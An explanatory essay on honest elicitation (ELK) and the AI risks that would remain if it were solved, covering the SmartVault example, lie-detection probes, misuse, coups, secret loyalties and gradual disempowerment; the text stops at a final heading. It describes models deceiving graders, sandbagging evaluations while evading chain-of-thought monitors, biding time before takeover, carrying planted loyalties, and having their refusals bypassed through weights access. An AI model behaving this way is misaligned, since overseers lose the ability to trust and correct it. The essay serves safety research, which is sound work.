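# The AI risks that would remain if models answered honestly

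## What honest elicitation is and what solving it would give

Honest elicitation is any method that gets an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, including things that people cannot check. AI safety researchers mostly call this eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, and argued that it is central to making powerful AI systems safe. "Latent" means hidden from whoever asks. A model's internal calculations may track a fact, such as that a camera has failed or that a piece of code contains a trap, even though nothing its users can see reveals it. In this literature, saying that a model "knows" a fact usually means little more than that its internal calculations track it.

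Solving honest elicitation would reduce one large worry about AI, which is that systems with unintended goals will hide what they are doing until people can no longer stop them. It would reduce other worries less, or hardly at all, since people can do plenty of harm with a model that answers honestly. How much risk would remain depends on exactly what a solution provides, which ARC's report describes fairly specifically.

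### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so the owner trains an AI system to do the job. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the vault executes one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

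The search selects action sequences by how good their predicted camera footage looks. A sequence that stops the thief and one that lets the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens can produce the same footage, so the search has no basis for favoring the first. But to predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must somehow have inferred that the picture will be there, so the information the owner needs is already inside the model. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera.

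The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output attached to the same model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough that people can be sure of the right answer. Developers would then hope that the reporter's honesty carries over to hard cases.

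Training a reporter on cases that people have labelled may not make it honest, because two different reporters would score equally well. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. Their answers agree as long as people can see what happened. Once a stronger system finds tampering that no human would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that all is well. And if the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator.

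ARC wants a training method that produces the direct translator regardless of how training shapes the model's internals. In this "worst-case" version of ELK, one coherent story in which a method fails is enough to reject the method, even if the story is unlikely.

### What would count as a solution

The report gives three conditions, measured against the model that the developer would have trained anyway.

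1. The new model runs in similar time.
2. When nobody asks it a question, it does its original task with a similar loss (the error score that training pushes down).
3. When somebody asks it a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer.

The conditions on running time and loss limit the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in speed, money or capability by using a safety method. A technique that made every model ten times slower would fail ARC's test even if the answers were flawless. ARC expects a worst-case solution to help even if humanity's response to AI is uncoordinated, presumably in part because developers would give up little by using it.

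The condition on answers depends on the word "knows", which the paper acknowledges it does not formally define. It uses three informal signs instead: the question is about something definite in the world, the AI understands how people use the relevant words, and some feature of the AI's computation tracks the fact, which helps the AI perform better. If all three hold and the answer is still false, the method has failed.

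Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, offer a more exact version, and it brings out something that is easy to miss. Suppose a question concerns a fact Y, say whether the sun shone yesterday, and the model has seen some measurements m. An answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if the model's own picture of the world, A, makes y the most probable value:

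Pr_A(Y = y | m) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | m) for every alternative y′.

An honest model can therefore be wrong. Honesty and truth provably coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information, but the honest answer of a model that falls short on either is only its best guess. For example, an honest model with no idea whether a rival state is planning an attack has nothing useful to reveal about it.

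### The questions it would not answer

ARC aims only at narrow elicitation, which means getting truthful answers to questions whose meaning is already clear to the person asking. It sets aside questions with fuzzy definitions, questions that need concepts people don't have yet, and events so far outside human understanding that nobody would think to ask about them.

An example in ARC's report shows which false explanations a narrow solution has to avoid. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. ARC would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since Alice already had no better account of the number. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine in his brain makes him say "Paris", the explanation that he learned it at school is clearly false, and a narrow solution must not give it.

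Narrow elicitation would not flag some kinds of manipulation. The ELK report imagines a person who sees a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer fixated on paperclips, and over the next five years comes to believe that making paperclips is a fine use of a life. No step in the person's thinking looks wrong. The report suggests that such cases might be caught by considering the other advertisements the person could equally well have seen. Almost none of them lead to paperclips, so the conclusion is suspect. The report concedes that this comparison requires a model to answer questions about worlds that never happened, which may go beyond ELK.

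ARC argues that narrow answers might still be enough, because AI systems only need to keep people safe while people grow wiser and settle the hard questions themselves. On this view, whether humans are alive and well is a mundane question, and if the answer ever becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. That seems right for theft and murder. It is much less clear for a slow change in which everyone stays fed and healthy but people gradually stop making the decisions that matter, since no single question about such a change has an alarming answer.

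### One step of four

Solving ELK would not amount to solving alignment, the wider problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. ARC's own plan makes the gap visible. Suppose, the authors write, that the best way to train extremely intelligent AI turned out to be rewarding it for delicious cakes. The resulting system, Cakey, receives a score from 1 to 10 for each cake, and once it is clever enough it stages a coup and forces everyone to award it tens for ever. To obtain Cakey's abilities without Cakey, they propose roughly this:

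1. Search for instructions with which a human, helped by AI, could bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to translate whatever opaque model of the world those instructions rely on into things people care about, such as whether the people in a predicted future are alive.
3. Have the assisted human score predicted futures by a cautious rule: keep people safe, keep options open, leave the large decisions to later generations.
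4. Train a new AI system on those scores.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the ELK step contains much of the difficulty, which may be right. It also concedes that the whole plan, even carried out perfectly, would leave some risk of takeover, because the final training could produce a system that wants power and bides its time, behaving well in training and catastrophically once deployed. The report expects the techniques behind an ELK solution to help here too, since both problems require favouring an honest policy over a dishonest one with the same training score. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has those techniques yet.

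A person supplies the scoring rule, and one of the listed assumptions is that the people involved are basically reasonable. Someone who wanted to run a country for life could follow the same four steps with a different rule.

### Where the methods stand

Nobody has published a worst-case solution. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results* it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposal. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's internal state, on the theory that true answers carry the most information. But a reporter could encode the information in its choice of phrasing, or in made-up answers to questions that people cannot settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the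 moon. ARC later described a more basic mathematical problem, how to formalise the presumption that things are independent, as central to its approach.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved theorems about the central worry. If the people or systems that grade a model's answers make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, then every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest and gives the answer the grader would give. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that looks only at behaviour may still produce a model that imitates them. This second result means that such a method can't guarantee honesty, though training may still usually produce honest models. The result also doesn't rule out methods that use evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction.

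Practical work has gone ahead without guarantees. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay of late 2025 adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls for training models in "introspective honesty", because models often fail to reveal their goals or latent knowledge. The essay adds that people can still check what current models do by reading the transcripts, so nobody has yet had to oversee a system too capable for them to follow. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training models to admit ordinary errors also made them more willing to confess hidden objectives when asked, a promising result of roughly the kind the essay calls for. The objectives came from written instructions, though, and the models had little incentive to hide them, so the result may not extend to goals learned in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains the model under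 oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and in use asks for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

Lie detection has the most data behind it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares four detectors, not all of them probes, and finds that all four are more accurate on more capable models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains more elaborate probes on a wider range of falsehoods than earlier work used, and reports that they are highly effective in one established test setting.

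A lie detector can work well on some kinds of lie and poorly on others. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested one detector on two kinds, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when researchers had instructed the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without such instruction. At its working threshold, it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from a small Llama model and 2% of those from a larger one. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies are subtle. However, subtle, unprompted lies are the ones an overseer would most want to catch for safety purposes.

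*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes even closer to the SmartVault problem. Its probes, trained on any one of five types of truth, worked on the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases built so that the user expects a falsehood. A probe that fails on these cases may have learned to track what the listener expects to hear, which is a small-scale version of the human simulator. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and also reports failures.

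Developers meanwhile rely on an easier substitute, which is to read the chain of thought that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that this has become harder. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor had, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning, and most of these findings come from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. The company also calls Astra better aligned, citing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But that fall is weaker evidence if the flagging relies on reasoning that has become less revealing. Several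 safety experts told Fortune, for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself. Astra passes data repeatedly through the same layers, and they worried that other companies might push that technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

### Three meanings of "solved"

Given all this, "suppose honest elicitation were solved" is a large supposition, and it comes in three strengths.

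- (A) A method exists.
- (B) Every frontier developer, meaning every company that builds the most capable models, uses it.
- (C) Misaligned takeover no longer happens: AI systems with goals their makers did not intend never gain lasting control over humanity's future.

ARC's research aims at A. Moving from A to B requires money, law or goodwill. Moving from B to C requires the rest of the cake plan or a replacement, and people who read the answers and stop when an answer is bad.

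The choice greatly affects the remaining share, which is the risk left after the solution divided by the total risk before it. Takeover contributes nothing to the remaining risk under C, by definition, but it might contribute a lot under A, through developers who never adopt the method. Subtracting takeover risk from the total won't give the remaining risk, because a world that avoids takeover is still exposed to the other risks.

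*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a useful way to sort those other risks. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, and misaligned takeover belongs in this category. Misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically. The paper adds a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely even when no system malfunctions and nobody is malicious. It compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

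Four risks remain in some form after honest elicitation. Misuse here means that people deliberately use AI to do serious harm, including to seize power. Accidents can have a structural cause, as when a developer in a race skips the method to save time or money and causes an accident that the method would have prevented. Multipolar conflict is costly conflict among several AI systems, or among parties that act through them. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone attempting a takeover.

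The categories overlap. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter reads the author as placing much of the danger in negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risk as overlapping with both. The overlap does little harm as long as no catastrophe is counted twice.

### Who asks, what they ask, and what they do next

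For each of these risks, three questions help to show what a truthful answer would change.

Only people with the necessary access and authority can question the model and hear its answers. Often this is the operator, the person or organisation that directs the model's work, and the operator may be the one causing the harm. Outsiders depend on what they are allowed to see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats lie detection as a job for an auditor, and the material its detector can use varies with the auditor's level of access.

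Does the question have a clear answer? Narrow elicitation promises nothing where it doesn't.

The person who hears the answer must also want to act on it. The SmartVault example is set up so that all three conditions hold. The owner does the asking, everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal, and the owner wants the diamond back. Outside the vault, they may not all hold, as when an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

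## Arguments about misuse: an honest model with a harmful operator

In misuse, the operator wants the harm, or wants something that requires it, unlike Uber's engineers, who knew they had switched off the emergency brake but did not want anyone to die. A truthful answer won't alarm such an operator and may even help them. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an essay about superintelligent AI, groups AI-assisted terrorism, coups, permanent dictatorship and concentrated power as "post-alignment risks", because they would remain even if someone solved the alignment problem.

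A less obvious worry is that making AI systems more trustworthy makes misuse more likely. If that holds for honesty, solving honest elicitation would remove much of the risk of misaligned takeover but increase the risk of misuse. The remaining share of risk would be larger than if misuse risk had not changed.

### The dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) state the worry as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. They call an AGI aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

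Suppose an AGI is misaligned and can overpower humanity. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather them and to stop people from interfering, which the literature calls instrumental convergence. Since this AGI can disempower humanity, it probably will.

If the AGI is aligned, it does what its operators want, and they may want something terrible. The assumption about its abilities still holds, so a small group in control of it could overpower everyone else by force, in secret, or by manipulating people into welcoming them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. If many people have access to an AGI, any one of them might try to overpower the rest.

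The dilemma rests partly on a demand for consistency, which seems right. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity should also believe that people who control an AGI could do so. The dilemma also depends on the claim that the worst kinds of misuse require alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a ten-year plan through a system that has plans of its own. On this view, progress in alignment makes AI takeover less likely but also makes AI more useful to the dictator.

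### From dilemma to tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung test both sides of the dilemma and end up with something weaker than they started with.

One objection to the argument that AI systems would try to take over is that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal about as well as an extreme amount, while trying to seize everything has drawbacks. Proponents reply that many goals, such as "maximize pleasure", have no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". They add that the drawbacks might be small for a sufficiently superior system. Such a system could also gather power while pursuing its goal more directly, much as people who know that water matters most for survival still look after the rest of their health.

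Another objection is that training may produce an AGI with a bundle of habits, triggered by different situations, rather than a single goal. The reply is that anything worth calling an AGI can presumably plan, and a planner will notice that power is useful. Even habits could include dangerous power-seeking if training favoured whatever worked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the takeover argument credible but not established, and concede that systems with limited goals, or with habits instead of plans, may be less inclined to take over. A misaligned system could therefore still be fairly safe in this respect.

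Simon Friederich argues for misuse risk almost from the definition of alignment. He says a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, even if they want to dominate other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the risk depends on whom the system is aligned with. People outside that group have reason to be afraid, since the system gives their interests no weight. But if the group includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is outside it, and the definitional argument fails.

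Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough to leave humanity in charge, but not enough to carry out a coup for its operators. Worse, a system might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack while remaining a takeover risk itself. Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system keeps its operators' original goals even if they change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system adopts their new goals. Long criminal plans usually need dynamic alignment because they change along the way.

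They conclude that alignment does not logically imply misuse, but that, other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk of takeover and raises the expected risk of misuse. They don't estimate the size of either effect, which they treat as an empirical question whose answer may differ between techniques. They add that a rise in misuse risk wouldn't by itself be a reason to give up on alignment, since the fall in takeover risk might outweigh it.

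The evidence from current techniques for these arguments is mostly that the techniques can be used for many purposes, including harmful ones. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, or on ratings that another AI produces from written principles, a method Anthropic calls "constitutional AI". "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers can also insert chosen patterns into a model's internal activity to make it more honest, or the opposite patterns to make it less honest. Any user can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, but retraining requires fine-tuning access, and changing internal activity requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

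The argument is most convincing for long plans in which many steps have to go right. Criminals can already get by with today's imperfectly aligned models, so better alignment probably helps less with fraud or a single hacking attempt than with holding a country against its will for thirty years.

### Honesty, obedience and refusal

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment in a way that is closer to obedience than to honesty. An honest model doesn't assert what it takes to be false. An obedient model carries out its operator's instructions, and one with refusals declines some of them. A model could be perfectly honest and decline every request, or it could lie to the public because its operator told it to. A solution that met ARC's conditions would leave the model's ordinary work much as it was, so it wouldn't directly make the model more obedient.

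The paper argues that training models to be helpful and honest makes them more likely to spread hazardous information, and that a model with too little of either quality would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. This is true up to a point, since a model that makes up chemistry is of little use to someone trying to misuse it. But the argument groups together two qualities with different effects. Helpfulness leads the model to answer the dangerous question, while honesty only affects whether the answer matches what the model knows. Uplift trials try to measure how much even a correct answer adds to what the questioner could have found elsewhere.

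Honesty can also help a harmful operator by letting the operator check whether the system will obey. Anyone who relies on an AI system to seize power has to worry that the system will keep the power for itself. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, one commenter argues that a person attempting such a coup would make things very easy for misaligned systems, because the plotter has to trust the AI and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. If that's right, plotters have a reason to hold back today. Honest answers would remove that reason, because a plotter could ask whether the system intended to hand over power and believe what it said. Fewer coups would end in misaligned takeover, but people would probably attempt more of them, and more would end with the plotter in charge.

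The same check would catch quiet resistance. Officials who dislike an order have always been able to obstruct it quietly, for instance by deliberately losing paperwork. But an AI system that deliberately worked badly for a tyrant would be deceiving its operator, and honest elicitation is supposed to expose such deception.

Honest elicitation may also get around refusals, because ARC's reporter is a tool that reads another model's internal state. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about weapons. The model still contains the knowledge it withholds, so someone with the weights could train a reporter to translate that knowledge without the refusal. A developer could train the reporter to refuse as well, but whoever holds the weights could undo that too. Nobody has built a reporter this good, so this is only an inference from the definition. But it implies that a very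 strong form of honest elicitation would weaken one of the main safeguards against misuse, at least for models whose weights outsiders can obtain.

So the dilemma applies mainly to obedience. It applies to honesty only to the extent that honesty helps an operator check that the model is obeying or extract knowledge it would otherwise withhold. This effect is probably smaller than the one Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind, and it matters most when wrongdoers control the system themselves.

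### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group take over a country. AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Truthful answers would affect each route differently, depending on who can ask, whether the question has a clear answer, and whether the listener will act on the answer.

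A coup ordinarily needs soldiers to move, officials to pass on orders and technicians to keep the power running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If AI systems do these jobs and obey one leader, the leader no longer has to win these people over. The systems can truthfully tell the leader that they will obey, and nothing about the arrangement needs to be secret, so honest elicitation has little to uncover.

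A parliament or a court might ask a more useful question, such as whether the systems would fire on protesters if the leader ordered it. The question is clear enough, although ELK may not extend to questions about events that may never happen. While human soldiers still make up most of the army, a parliament can act on the answer by withholding money or insisting on different training. An honest answer comes too late once the parliament would have to rely on systems that obey the leader to enforce its decision.

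Honest elicitation has more to offer against secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has intentionally caused to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others it affects. A narrow loyalty appears only in response to a particular trigger and produces one fixed action, while a model with a broad loyalty looks for opportunities in every interaction and uses its own judgment about how to help. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* presents the broad kinds as the most concerning, and describes a near future in which AI models do most knowledge work and companies deploy them throughout the economy.

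No known system has such a broad loyalty, but there is a partial precedent. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's information about its own origins. The case also shows a limit of asking a model about its loyalties, since an honest model could report that it favours somebody's opinions but may be unable to say whether anyone intended it to.

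A solution to honest elicitation would probably work better against broad loyalties, which are the more dangerous kind, than against narrow ones. A model with a broad loyalty has to judge in every conversation what would benefit its principal, so it must keep track of who the principal is and what the principal wants. This fits ARC's informal test for knowledge well. A narrow loyalty may be little more than a learned link between a trigger and a response. The model may not represent that link as a loyalty, so it could honestly deny having one and be wrong. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly says that narrow loyalties based on simple associations may leave fainter traces for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to detect.

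Present methods are a long way from this. The agenda reports that auditors who simply questioned models with deliberately installed loyalties or hidden objectives either failed or had mixed success. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the accompanying position paper, concludes that secret loyalties need technical defences. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company has written into its published rules, but that a secret loyalty is meant to evade them.

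*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* is more optimistic, and gives five reasons why these loyalties should be easier to defend against than misaligned AI:

- Whoever installs a loyalty may produce a way of detecting it at the same time.
- Defenders only need to monitor the chat logs between humans and AI systems, and do not have to monitor everything the models produce.
- Loyalties at different companies are unlikely to match, so one company's model can check another's.
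- Defenders only have to catch a loyalty once for each principal.
- The list of plausible principals is fairly short.

Two of these would become much stronger with honest elicitation. A short list of principals means that an auditor can go through it and ask about each name. And the same post expects an attacker to have an automated AI researcher do most of the installation. If so, there is a witness. An auditor could ask that system whether anyone has instructed it to make another model favour a particular person, which is a plain question about an event. (The witness may be a copy that the attacker has since deleted, so the auditor would still need to have kept the records or the system itself.)

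Whether an audit finds a secret loyalty then depends on who the auditor is. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems as actors who might tamper with a model, and gives ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for insiders. A company can question its own models, and it has good reason to look for a loyalty planted by a foreign state, or by a misaligned system in its successor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds a harder case, an executive at the AI company. An executive who installed the loyalty may also appoint the people who run the audit, choose their questions and decide who reads the answers. The agenda recommends that companies distrust everyone with access to the training process, including executives, and that governments obtain their testing tools from a different source than the models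 they test. It warns that attackers could compromise safety monitors too, and they could presumably do the same to a tool for honest elicitation.

**Exclusive access.** If only a few people can use the strongest systems, then by default only those people can question them. A regulator with a legal right of access might ask what the systems worked on last month. Some of the work would be clearly harmful, such as an attack on another country's electricity grid. Other work would be harder to judge. For example, a system that drafts emergency laws may be helping a government prepare for a flood or abolish elections, and its operators may not have told it which.

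Wider access would help, but it weakens other safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publishing the weights of powerful models gives more people the chance to misuse them, whereas restricting access to a few people or organisations risks concentrating power. Publication lets independent researchers study and question a model freely, but it also lets anyone with enough computing power run a private copy that no outsider can question. A company can give auditors access without publishing the weights, which looks better than either extreme, but somebody has to make the company do it.

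### Asking a model what its user is doing

Many wrongdoers are customers who don't control the whole system. Their requests pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can ask an honest model what each customer seems to be using it for. This is an ordinary question to ask, and the developer, which usually doesn't want to help with a bombing, can close the account. Honest answers would help more with this form of misuse than with any other.

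Even a model that never lies would be an imperfect detector of misuse, because its answers can be no better than its evidence and a careful criminal will withhold that evidence. A customer can split a project into harmless-looking pieces, use several accounts or send the revealing part to a rival company's model. Attackers can also lie to the model, as the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did when it presented its hacking as security testing. If asked whether a customer is a criminal, an honest model would often have to answer "probably not, but I can't tell". A developer who acted on every suspicion would cut off many chemists and security researchers, but one who waited for certainty would miss the careful attackers.

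Honest elicitation also raises a privacy problem. A method that lets a company find out what its customers are really doing could let a government find out which of them are organising a strike. Both uses involve truthful answers to clear questions, so someone has to decide which questions the company may ask.

None of this helps when someone can run a model without its developer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less capable than the strongest closed models, but a person who runs one on private hardware is the only one who can question it. The same is true of someone who steals a closed model's weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat such a thief as effectively a designer, able to retrain the system for their own purposes.

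### A truthful model that refuses

Someone could object that this discussion assumes an honest model that does as it's told, and that no major developer is trying to build one. An honest model can refuse to plan a coup, as long as it doesn't pretend that it lacks the ability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept much of this. They expect that an AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would succeed in most cases, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

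Honest elicitation could make refusals more reliable. Developers can currently test whether a model refuses only in situations they have thought of. An auditor could ask an honest model whether it would also refuse an order from the chief executive, or whether any wording would get it to comply. The answer would only be the model's best prediction, but it would usefully supplement testing.

Defenders could also trust AI systems to search for weaknesses in software, screen orders for dangerous materials and check other AI systems. It is hard to say whether these gains would outweigh those of attackers. They might well do so against a lone terrorist, who needs only one success and can put up with an unreliable system. Honesty would add fairly little to such an attack, while defenders who rely on AI across thousands of hospitals and power stations badly need it to be truthful. A coup is different,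 because the plotters also need reliable systems, and if they already run the government, they control most of the defences.

The objection assumes that someone other than the wrongdoer chooses what the model refuses and can keep it that way. This is roughly true when the wrongdoer is an ordinary customer, though jailbreaks remain a problem. It isn't true when the wrongdoers are the model's designers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, and note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour from earlier training. A company's models may refuse harmful requests from its own staff today, but only because the company decided they should, and a government could force it to reverse that decision. The company also faces commercial pressure, since few people want to pay for an assistant that resists them.

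A developer might try to make some refusals permanent, so that even the developer couldn't remove them. This would protect against a coup from inside the company. But it would conflict with corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system, because anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it. Many safety researchers want corrigibility as protection against misaligned takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that researchers study whether a tendency to preserve goals, which people usually regard as a danger, could make misuse harder without adding too much takeover risk.

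Honest elicitation might ease this conflict a little. Making a model's goals permanent would be less reckless if the model could first report them truthfully. But the developers could still have chosen badly, and they could not correct the mistake. The alternative is to leave refusals changeable and divide the authority to change them, so that a chief executive or a president cannot do it alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect legal and organisational measures of this sort to involve fewer tradeoffs than technical alignment work. Mandatory risk assessments by third parties with full access, know-your-customer rules for companies, and clear liability for harm could each reduce misuse without making takeover more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want safety evaluations to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal the weights, as well as by ordinary users. An evaluator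 who could rely on the model's answers could do this much better, provided that the evaluator does not report to the designers.

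## Arguments about gradual disempowerment: when institutions stop needing people

People could lose their say over governments, companies and public life even if nobody misused AI to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this risk, gradual disempowerment, is real, both in a paper of that name and in a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that most work on catastrophic AI risk, including research on keeping AI systems honest, has focused on deliberate misuse and sudden takeover. If they are right, much of this risk might remain even if honest elicitation were completely solved.

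### Why institutions serve people

Governments, companies and media organisations serve ordinary people imperfectly, but better than they might. One reason is that people exert explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that these institutions can't run without human participation. A government needs clerks, soldiers, taxpayers and enough public consent to keep order. A company needs workers and customers, and a television channel needs writers and an audience. These people can strike, emigrate, refuse an order or stop watching, so leaders who treat them too badly tend to lose ground to rivals who don't.

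AI could remove institutions' need for people. A company or tax office can replace its accountants with a cheaper and better AI system without doing anything sinister. But once most organisations have done the same, people lose the leverage they had from threatening to withdraw their labour. Explicit control weakens too, because voters and shoppers have less money and understand less about how institutions work.

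In the economy, people lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions. In politics, a government that taxes AI companies and runs its offices on AI has little practical reason to keep citizens content. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the predicted end point as an effective, AI-governed bureaucracy without mechanisms for democratic participation. In culture, AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, disputes much of the paper in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* but thinks it makes a great point about culture. Until now, an ideology that stopped its followers from working tended to disappear because they couldn't support themselves, but such an ideology can spread if AI does the work.

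Each change speeds up the others. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbyists and for media that favour automation. People who see human decision-making as slow and risky will object less when a ministry automates another department. A ministry that depends on AI also has more reason to help the companies that supply it.

Gradual disempowerment could begin well before AI replaces anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, then important work will reflect those values less even while people still hold the jobs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will combine people and AI agents, and that others will drop people altogether where agents are faster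 or cheaper. Neither prediction implies that people will lose control of society as a whole.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

An example with invented figures shows how the drift might start. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30%, and each dollar it spends on schools eventually adds $5 to wages. The government gets back $1.50 in tax, so even a finance minister who cares only about revenue has a reason to build schools. Then AI systems take over most of the jobs school-leavers did, and a dollar spent on schools adds only 50 cents to wages. The government now gets back 15 cents, while a dollar spent on power lines for data centres brings in $1.50 in taxes on AI companies.

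The minister may still keep schools open, because parents vote and education may seem worthwhile for its own sake. But cutting the schools budget, which used to cost the treasury money, now saves it money. The same is true of clinics, commuter trains and anything else that keeps workers productive. If three AI companies pay four-fifths of all tax, a hint that one of them may move abroad will worry the minister more than a general strike. A few years later, the police and the tax office also run on AI, and the government can collect money and keep order without much cooperation from citizens. Elections still take place, but a party that promises to tax the AI companies more would have to govern through systems that those companies supply.

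Countries that depend on oil revenue have had a version of this problem for decades. *when capital buys intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches citizens, with Norway, which spends its petroleum wealth on social services. So the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it treats people. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse and work on the rigs.

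Truthful answers could speed the process up. Suppose a minister asks an honest model which cuts would cost the treasury least over the next ten years, and the correct answer is schools. The minister has access to the model, the question is clear and the minister acts on the answer. All the conditions that made honesty useful in the SmartVault hold, yet the citizens are worse off. Asking how much say citizens would have in thirty years might produce a more alarming answer, but with an election in two years the minister has little reason to ask. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats this kind of short-sightedness as central to the problem.

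### Measured goals and the production web

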